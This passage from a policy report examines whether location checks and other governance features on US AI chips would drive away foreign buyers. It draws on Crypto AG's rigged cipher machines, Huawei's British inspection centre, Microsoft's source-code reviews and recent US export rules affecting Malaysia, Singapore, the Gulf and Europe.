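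GPDel judged the revocation unlawful and saw no legal reason to hold up the shipments. The government's reply, the Bundesrat's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), rejected this criticism and defended the revocation as a way to check the goods before export. By then prosecutors had closed the criminal case. They accepted that Crypto AG had exported weakened machines, but found that Swiss law had allowed the intelligence cooperation since 2002.

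Confirmation therefore seriously hurt the company's business, but the best-documented damage came from the Swiss government rather than from departing customers. The 15 applications suggest that some foreign buyers still expected deliveries months after the revelations, although they may have ordered beforehand. More than a dozen countries were still using the company's products in February 2020, but nobody can tell how many would have remained customers if exports had continued.

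Switzerland's wider reputation apparently suffered little. The Swiss Federal Council reported that hardly any foreign governments had reacted and that the case had not damaged Swiss credibility. But the Council had an interest in saying so, and governments that learned their messages had been read may have preferred not to publicize it.

The Swiss parliamentary committee, GPDel, was stricter about Switzerland's own purchases, recommending that the federal government buy no encryption from foreign suppliers. Swiss authorities had never received weak machines from Crypto AG, and GPDel attributed their security partly to being able to test the equipment and influence its design. It believed this was possible only with suppliers that develop and build their products in Switzerland. Few countries could apply the same rule to AI chips.

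### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

Crypto AG's history is a good reason to doubt a vendor's assurance that its product has no hidden functions. Bühler and many of his colleagues spoke honestly about machines they did not know were rigged. Nvidia's denials could likewise be sincere but wrong, though nobody has produced evidence that they are. Crypto AG also made two versions of its machines, and a product is easier to weaken for one group of customers if they receive their own model. This lends some weight to the argument in Chinese state media that a function hidden in the H20 would harm almost no one outside China.

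These arguments concern secret functions, and they would apply even if Congress had never considered location checks. Crypto AG did not tell its customers that its machines gave the CIA a way in. Neither passing nor rejecting the Chip Security Act would show whether Nvidia's chips contain secret functions.

A public law could still drive some buyers away faster than the rumours about Crypto AG did. Many governments kept their machines because the allegations might have been false, but buyers would have no such doubt about a published requirement. They would, however, know the terms in advance, unlike Crypto AG's customers, who unknowingly paid foreign intelligence services to read their messages.

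The harm is also very different. A weakened cipher machine fails at its only job, keeping secrets, and encourages its owner to send secrets that others can read. A GPU that answers a ping still does its job and reveals little beyond its rough location. A hidden function that copied a customer's models or files would be much closer to Crypto AG.

The CIA could read its targets' messages for decades without their noticing, but a government that remotely shut down a rival's chips would reveal the function to every other customer the first time it did so. A government therefore has a reason to save remote shutdown for a serious crisis, when the chips' owner would have the least time to find replacements.

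## Whether disclosure and inspection restore buyers' trust

Supporters of location checks expect foreign buyers to tolerate a feature that is public, limited and open to inspection, even if those buyers would fear a hidden one. After the Snowden disclosures, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco tried to prove their good faith to wary customers. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei had let British inspectors read its source code since 2010. Inspection helped Huawei keep selling in Britain for about a decade, but none of these efforts is known to have won back a government that had rejected the supplier.

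### Source code at Microsoft and IBM

Long before Snowden's disclosures, Microsoft let Chinese officials read some of its source code, the text programmers write, which is then translated into machine instructions. In September 2003, a state testing body in Beijing opened a review lab where it and seven partners, including a research institute under a security ministry, had controlled access to Windows source code, according to Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003).

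Microsoft (2016) reported that nearly 40 countries and international organisations were taking part in the wider programme by October 2016, and that the company was adding "transparency centers" around the world. Fortune's *How Microsoft Is Trying to Calm Fears About Spy ‘Back Doors’* (2016) describes the one in Brasília, where officials from Latin America and the Caribbean could read code behind reinforced walls. Microsoft also announced a centre in Beijing, where visitors could examine products by hand or with testing tools but could not change what Microsoft delivered, according to Vanian's *Here’s One Way Microsoft Is Trying To Improve Relations in China* (2016). This restriction protected other customers from tampering by a visiting agency, but it also left visitors with no control over what Microsoft shipped afterwards.

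Access to Windows code did little for Microsoft's sales to the Chinese state. Chinese organisations had been able to read the code for almost ten years when the Snowden documents appeared, but officials still grew suspicious. Microsoft then made Windows 10 China Government Edition. Several agencies adopted it, but it was not adopted as widely as the company had hoped, its former China head told Reuters (*Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window*, carried by The Standard). Microsoft says Beijing has never accepted a foreign operating system as compliant with its 2017 "safe and reliable" procurement guidelines. Agencies can still use Windows, but they face extra security checks and approvals. Reuters reviewed six government procurement guides published between December 2023 and May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth attached extra requirements to the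 government edition.

This doesn't prove that Chinese inspectors still feared a backdoor. Beijing was also promoting Chinese software, which was improving, and industrial policy can still exclude a product that passes inspection. Microsoft did better with private companies such as ByteDance, which uses Microsoft's cloud to manage data abroad. But those companies needed Western technology to serve Western customers, so their business is weak evidence that code review reassured anyone.

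IBM offered less access. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was letting officials from China's industry ministry examine source code. IBM told Fortune (2015) that it was giving "limited demonstrations of specific aspects of our technology" at its own secure sites. It also said its procedures prevented anyone from releasing, copying or altering the code, according to iTnews' *IBM letting governments review its source code*, but it did not disclose which products it was showing or for how long. Officials who cannot take the code away cannot compile it themselves and compare the result with the software on their ministry's IBM machines. At most, they could establish that the code they were shown looked clean. There is no public evidence that these reviews brought back any of the state customers IBM had lost.

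### Cisco's deliveries

Inspecting source code would not have helped Cisco's customers, because NSA staff had altered the equipment after it left the factory. In March 2015, Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company was shipping equipment for its most sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, some of them vacant (The Register, *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops*, 2015). This would make it harder for an agency to pick out a particular ministry's order.

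Cisco had changed its deliveries without opening anything to inspection. Customers still could not tell what had happened to a box on the way, and had to trust Cisco to keep the real destination from American agencies. In CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses*, Stewart acknowledged that Cisco lost control of a box once a carrier had it. The risk of tampering was low for most customers, but he warned that a dedicated team was more likely to succeed at least once if it kept trying for a very long time. He added that Cisco was working on better ways for customers to check their equipment on arrival.

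Outsiders cannot tell whether the disguised deliveries affected Cisco's sales, because the company had good reason not to name the customers concerned. Chinese ministries had already dropped its products from their direct-purchase list by then. Disguising deliveries could not reassure a buyer who objected to Cisco itself or to the laws it had to obey.

### Microsoft's German cloud

Microsoft designed its German cloud, introduced in 2015 for customers in highly regulated industries, to limit its own access to their data. It placed the data in centres in Magdeburg and Frankfurt under the control of a "data trustee", T-Systems, which is part of Deutsche Telekom. Deutsche Telekom promised that the data would stay in Germany. If an American agency ordered Microsoft to hand over a German customer's files, Microsoft was not supposed to be able to reach them without the German trustee's cooperation.

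Verizon had lost its government contract over concern about what US law could require, and the trustee addressed that kind of concern. The trustee was less useful against a hidden function, because the software still came from Microsoft.

Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for Azure Germany in August 2018 and later set 29 October 2021 as the closing date, according to its *Welcome to Azure Germany*. Microsoft said that customers' needs had shifted and that isolation from its global network made the service less flexible. In *High prices and issues with stability, performance and security*, Nextcloud blamed the problems listed in the title. Nextcloud sells rival software and so had a reason to criticise the service, but Microsoft advertised the replacement data centres as fully connected and competitively priced, which suggests that Nextcloud was at least partly right about the price.

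The replacement kept data in Germany but followed Microsoft's standard global model. Nothing suggests that T-Systems had failed as a trustee. Too few customers seem to have valued the protection enough to accept a separate and probably more expensive service. A location check needs only a few servers, so a trustee for AI chips might cost much less, though someone would still have to pay for it.

### Huawei's inspection centre in Britain

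Huawei accepted much deeper inspection than any of these American companies. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, oversaw the work. Outside auditors checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

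The inspectors could read Huawei's source code and build test networks like those of British phone companies. In 2018, fewer than 40 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes 4G base station software that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, in four versions, which made it very hard to keep them all up to date. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to include code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

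Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. Its head had said there was no evidence of spying, according to PortSwigger's *Security concerns but no evidence of spying tied to Chinese vendor*. But the board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term, since an attacker can exploit a careless flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

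Even so, Huawei kept its access for a while. In January 2020 the British government decided to bar it from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. NCSC (2020) classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor", citing its large market share, its poor engineering and Chinese cyberattacks on Britain. It also cited a 2017 Chinese intelligence law under which Beijing could order the company to act against British interests. The NCSC did not claim to have found a backdoor.

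In May 2020, the United States cut Huawei off from American technology for designing and making chips. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products with new tools that British inspectors had never seen, which would make oversight much harder and perhaps impossible. In July, ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). The government issued legal directions to 35 network operators in October 2022 (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

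The government gave the sanctions as its reason for the ban, but they mattered so much because Huawei was already a high-risk vendor. The NCSC advised operators to use such a vendor only under a special plan that the NCSC had designed and oversaw, and Huawei's plan depended on HCSEC's inspections. Suppliers outside the high-risk category did not need such a plan.

Other Western governments have restricted suppliers, or proposed to, because of their ties to a foreign country, without running an inspection centre. In 2018 Australia shut Huawei out of its 5G networks, citing the risk from vendors likely to receive orders from a foreign government that conflicted with Australian law. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, which would have let it exclude suppliers with ties to those countries from essential infrastructure,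 whatever an inspection of their products had found. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that EU governments dropped the idea in December for fear of Chinese retaliation, but that regulators would still be able to ban individual suppliers.

The CAC's suspicion of Nvidia follows similar reasoning, and Beijing can fairly cite the precedent. But Britain published years of technical findings about Huawei, whereas the CAC has published none about the H20. Britain also knew that the 2017 law gave China the power to compel suppliers, yet it at first limited Huawei to a 35% share rather than banning it completely.

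### From source code to the delivered chip

Devices run binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. An inspector who wants to show that a device is clean therefore has to do more than read:

1. Examine the source code and find nothing hostile in it.
2. Compile the code with the same tools and settings as the maker.
3. Compare the result with the binary on the delivered device.
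4. Repeat all this for every update.

HCSEC struggled with the second and third steps, which it called establishing "binary equivalence". Some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same source, and its build computers held leftovers from earlier work. The inspectors reproduced one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version. More than eight years after HCSEC opened, its oversight board could not be confident that the code HCSEC had examined was the code running in British networks.

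Huawei did make progress. In 2020 it supplied eight product builds that inspectors could link to their source code, and it promised to do the same for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from December, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). But December was also the last month in which British operators could buy new 5G equipment from Huawei, and the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the company's software that year.

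Even a perfect match would leave the first step in doubt. GCHQ acknowledged years earlier that nobody could go through so much code and "be absolutely confident you have found everything", according to ISPreview. A skilled saboteur can also disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake, as Crypto AG's owners required, so an inspector might find the flaw without recognising its purpose.

Inspecting an AI chip would be harder in some ways. Checking that the firmware matches the inspected code doesn't show what the circuits do, and the most thorough way to examine the circuits destroys the chip. Software updates may also come too often to inspect. The NCSC's target was for HCSEC to evaluate each relevant product every two years, but a data centre may need to update its GPU software several times in that period. Its owner would have to either delay security fixes until the inspectors finish or run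 code that nobody independent has checked.

It is much easier to check what a documented function does. If Nvidia published the format of a ping reply, an operator could record the traffic and confirm that the replies contained only a signature. This would support the claim that the location check is limited, but it would not rule out other, dormant functions in the chip. The CAC asked Nvidia about backdoors in general, so a well-documented location check would answer only a small part of its question.

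### What openness could do for AI chips

The measures discussed for AI chips in 2025 and 2026 each deal with a different weakness in the earlier attempts.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Earlier weakness it would address | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring agent, but its firmware is closed | IBM's visitors could not take the code away and test it | Whether the circuits, or the next update, contain something else |
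| Independent verification servers | CSET proposes a body certified by BIS | Customers had to rely on the vendor's own account of what it did | The operator would still be subject to US law, as Verizon was |
| Inspection at the customer's site | The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would accept periodic audits | Cisco's customers could not see whether anyone had altered a delivery, if auditors also tested the hardware | Functions hidden in the original design |

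Open firmware would be the most useful addition for a buyer who fears a backdoor, if the buyer could compile it into an exact copy of Nvidia's binary. The buyer could then compare the firmware measurement that a chip signs during attestation with its own compiled version, instead of relying on Nvidia's servers to do so. The buyer would still have to trust that the chip measures its firmware accurately.

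The bill's on-site audits are meant to let the US government confirm that chips have not moved, and the buyer would learn nothing from them about the chip's design. Joint inspection could serve both sides if American inspectors counted the chips while engineers chosen by the buyer's government tested samples from the same delivery. Few governments have the specialists to do this testing. HCSEC struggled to recruit enough of them even in Britain, and it had the advantage of source code supplied by the maker of the products it examined.

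Neither the measures in the table nor the bill's clause on kill switches would stop Congress from passing a stricter law later. A local trustee on the German model could at least limit what Washington learned in the meantime. A body in Malaysia, for example, could run the landmark servers there, keep the timings to itself and tell BIS only whether each chip had passed. BIS would then have to trust a Malaysian institution to report failures by Malaysian companies, and it might insist on auditing the trustee.

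## How buyers outside China weigh the risk of US control

Beijing has tended to limit purchases of American chips based on how many Chinese chips its companies can get, so requiring location checks might cost US vendors few sales there. Most of the commercial cost would come from buyers elsewhere: Gulf states building huge data centres, South-East Asian countries where Washington suspects diversion, and European governments uneasy about American suppliers.

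### Two forecasts and no sales figures

The industry expects a mandate to drive these buyers away. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade group, wrote the DQ India commentary that warned of deepening American control. Flynn predicted that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free", and that allies would have to choose between faster American technology and Chinese technology that seemed more private. TechNet, another industry group, says the bill raises concerns about data sovereignty, a country's authority over data held on its territory. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit because buyers may see their chips as politically neutral.

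Flynn cites some countries that want to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and others that have banned certain American products from government use. These cases show that distrust exists even without a tracking mandate, but not how much a mandate would add.

The CAIS Action Fund predicts that location checks would instead let BIS approve more exports. Some members of Congress are indeed reluctant to allow wider sales abroad because Chinese-owned subsidiaries might divert the chips, as Perlo (2026) reported for NBC News in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The industry support in the headline came from six companies in the tracking business.

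Neither side has produced a survey of foreign chip buyers or any sales data. Sales data are unlikely to exist yet, because the Chip Security Act is not law and Nvidia announced its own compulsory checks for foreign cloud companies only on 30 November 2026. The best available evidence is how buyers have reacted to other American conditions.

### What the Gulf states agreed to

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.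 It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The first large licences for Gulf companies took another six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish in detail. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In January 2026 Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI and chips.

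These conditions are more intrusive than a ping because they affect whose equipment a company may use and what it must report to a foreign government. The two Gulf governments accepted them, which is good evidence that some buyers will tolerate American oversight if the reward is large enough. The reward may not arrive in full, however. G42's licence covered only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the preliminary agreement had set aside for it.

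The UAE has also refused American conditions. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying the F-35 fighter jet, citing "sovereign operational restrictions" among its reasons. The US had wanted assurances about Huawei's role in the country's phone networks. The UAE had just ordered 80 French Rafale fighters, so it could wait, although it described them as an addition to the F-35 rather than a substitute. In 2025 it had no comparable alternative supplier of AI chips.

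### The November 2026 export rule

The BIS rule of November 2026 gave Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand much less choice. Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement covers transfers within those countries as well as imports, so a Malaysian company needs American permission to sell advanced AI chips to another company in Malaysia. When an American-owned buyer uses an exemption from the requirement, the seller has to report the transaction.

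Another part of the rule applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. BIS adds together the scores of data centres that share work over a network. The restriction also covers later resales and changes of use, even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase.

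Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have from 19 November until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January, but the rule is already in force.

The rule's official purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop Chinese users from evading export controls by renting chips in third countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Commerce Department was under pressure to show it was cracking down after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Foreign buyers had three days after seeing the text before they had to comply.

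The rule only partly supports the case for location checks. Supporters had warned of this kind of country-wide restriction, but the rule's exemption depends on where a company's parent is based. A Malaysian operator still needs a licence even if it can prove the location of every chip, while the local subsidiary of an American company may not need one.

### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

In July 2025, before the new American rule, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export or transshipment of high-performance American AI chips. When the rule appeared, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data-centre operators to comply. The country had a lot to lose. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data-centre investment there at nearly $100 billion since 2021. The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had formally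 set out its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

Two weeks later Johari complained that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies. His complaint, that Malaysia had too little information about the chips, is almost the opposite of the fear the industry attributes to foreign governments. He could get the names from the register that the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep, if Washington agreed to share it.

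Malaysia was willing to police American chips, but Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that the country would not accept conditions preventing companies from China or elsewhere from investing and producing chips there.

Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use advanced chips, as it had in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed. Wong added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that use it to evade them. Figures from 2025 attribute 22% of Nvidia's global revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips are used there, and most go straight to other countries. Wong thought Singapore could manage a fall in that trade and was more concerned about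 supplies for local users.

*S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had similar priorities and wanted legitimate companies to keep their access to AI infrastructure. The country's home affairs ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help with its smuggling cases despite repeated requests.

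None of these ministers publicly objected to surveillance or backdoors, and both governments responded to tighter control by asking how to keep buying. The ministers may have kept such worries to themselves while asking Washington for chips, however, and private data-centre owners, who would be subject to the checks, may see things differently.

Buyers outside China have few alternatives to US chips. Huawei's Ascend processors are the main one, but the CAIS Action Fund puts production at 200,000 a year, compared with estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20 alone. The UAE's preliminary agreement covered two and a half times Huawei's output. Production has probably grown since that estimate. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. ITI's president told a House committee that China's technology was increasingly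 competitive in developing markets, and cited a July 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei was seeking AI chip customers in the Middle East and South-East Asia (Oxman, 2026). However, Huawei was then offering only a few thousand chips of an older model. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips in May 2025, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The South Korean company FuriosaAI received its first production batch of 4,000 inference cards in January 2026. No company in the four countries CSIS names is known to sell chips for training large models in numbers comparable to Nvidia's.

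### The F-35 "kill switch"

European buyers have worried more openly about American control. CSIS compares AI chips with the F-35 and says that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland walked back or reconsidered purchases of the jet, partly because its software might give Washington control over it.

The fear spread in March 2025, when Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. Europeans asked whether he could also disable the F-35 jets that America had sold them. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch in the jets was "more than just a rumour", but gave no proof. He added that grounding them through the American mission-planning system would be easier. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that there was a kill switch, and the Belgian and Swiss militaries said that nobody could control their jets remotely.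 No evidence of a kill switch has emerged.

Most F-35 operators do, however, depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the jet recognise enemy radar. A country cut off from these could keep flying for a time, but with fewer working aircraft and increasingly outdated data.

The three countries CSIS mentions are weaker examples than they seem. Spain had promised to spend most of its new defence money in Europe, and in August 2025 it ruled out the F-35 in favour of European aircraft. Portugal's defence minister questioned how predictable the United States was as an ally, but Portugal had no order to cancel. Switzerland's dispute was mainly about price, and in December 2025 its government chose to buy fewer F-35s rather than a different model.

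Denmark had a more pressing reason to worry, because Trump wanted to acquire Greenland. Rasmus Jarlov, who chairs the Danish parliament's defence committee, said publicly that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. Denmark still announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more of the jets.

### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions restricted the services American companies could provide him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

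Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. It acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but public accounts do not establish who closed the account or who decided to. Washington has not cut off the entire court, which was the wider fear. The court nevertheless confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. The court was a small customer, with about 1,800 workstations, but other public bodies noticed its decision.

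A month after the report about Khan, Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft France executive, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent. He added that this had not happened. His answer concerned what US law could require of Microsoft, not flaws in its products.

European governments have since taken several steps to reduce this exposure:

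- Denmark's digital ministry began replacing Microsoft Office with open-source software in 2025.
- The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email system in October 2025, under a plan that predated Trump's second term.
- The European Commission opened a €180 million tender for cloud services that month and published criteria for scoring how far suppliers are exposed to foreign laws.
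- France announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would switch from Microsoft Teams and Zoom to a French video service by 2027.

These measures cover email, office software and cloud services, for which European or open-source replacements exist. Europe's efforts to build its own AI computing power, however, have relied on American chips. Deutsche Telekom advertises its AI data centre in Munich as a sovereign service for German industry, and planned it around up to 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. The French AI company Mistral chose 18,000 Nvidia chips for its first large data centre. In both cases a European operator manages the customers' data, but Nvidia supplies the processors and their closed firmware.

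### A feature or the law behind it

In the European episodes, people distrusted American political and legal power more than any particular technical feature. Closing Khan's email account didn't require a backdoor, because an administrator can close any account, and the sanctions were the reason for doing so. Similarly, F-35 operators would depend on American spare parts even if the aircraft had no kill switch.

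In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. It warned that the bill could send foreign customers to competitors because of the "perceived unreliability of U.S. supply". The bill included no tracking feature, yet the association predicted much the same damage as it later did for the Chip Security Act. Customers may dislike any sign that Washington might interfere with their orders, or the association may predict lost customers whenever it opposes a bill. In either case, its forecast provides little evidence about location checks in particular.

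Refusing the feature would not free a buyer from American power either. The November rule requires no new chip functions, but it still restricts whom a data centre in Johor can serve. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology. A processor designed in France and manufactured in Taiwan could fall under that rule, which weakens the CSIS argument that European chips would be free of American conditions. Even Huawei's products carry some legal risk, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export rules.

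A governance feature matters most for chips the buyer already has. An export ban stops future shipments but leaves installed GPUs running, so the owner has months or years to adjust. A kill switch or an expiring licence would take away that time. A ping check on a chip's location would not, but it would make other US rules easier to enforce, because an operator that moved chips to another country without permission would be more likely to get caught.

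An honest Malaysian operator might readily accept compulsory reports to an American company if they led to faster licences. A European ministry has less to gain, because Washington has not made it apply for licences under the country rule. The reports could also count against Nvidia when officials score suppliers for exposure to foreign law. Without another source of chips, the ministry would probably ask for an inspector or a European-run server before it changed supplier. Its bargaining position would improve if Huawei or a European company could fill a large order. Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than fighter jets, so the ministry would not have to wait decades to switch.
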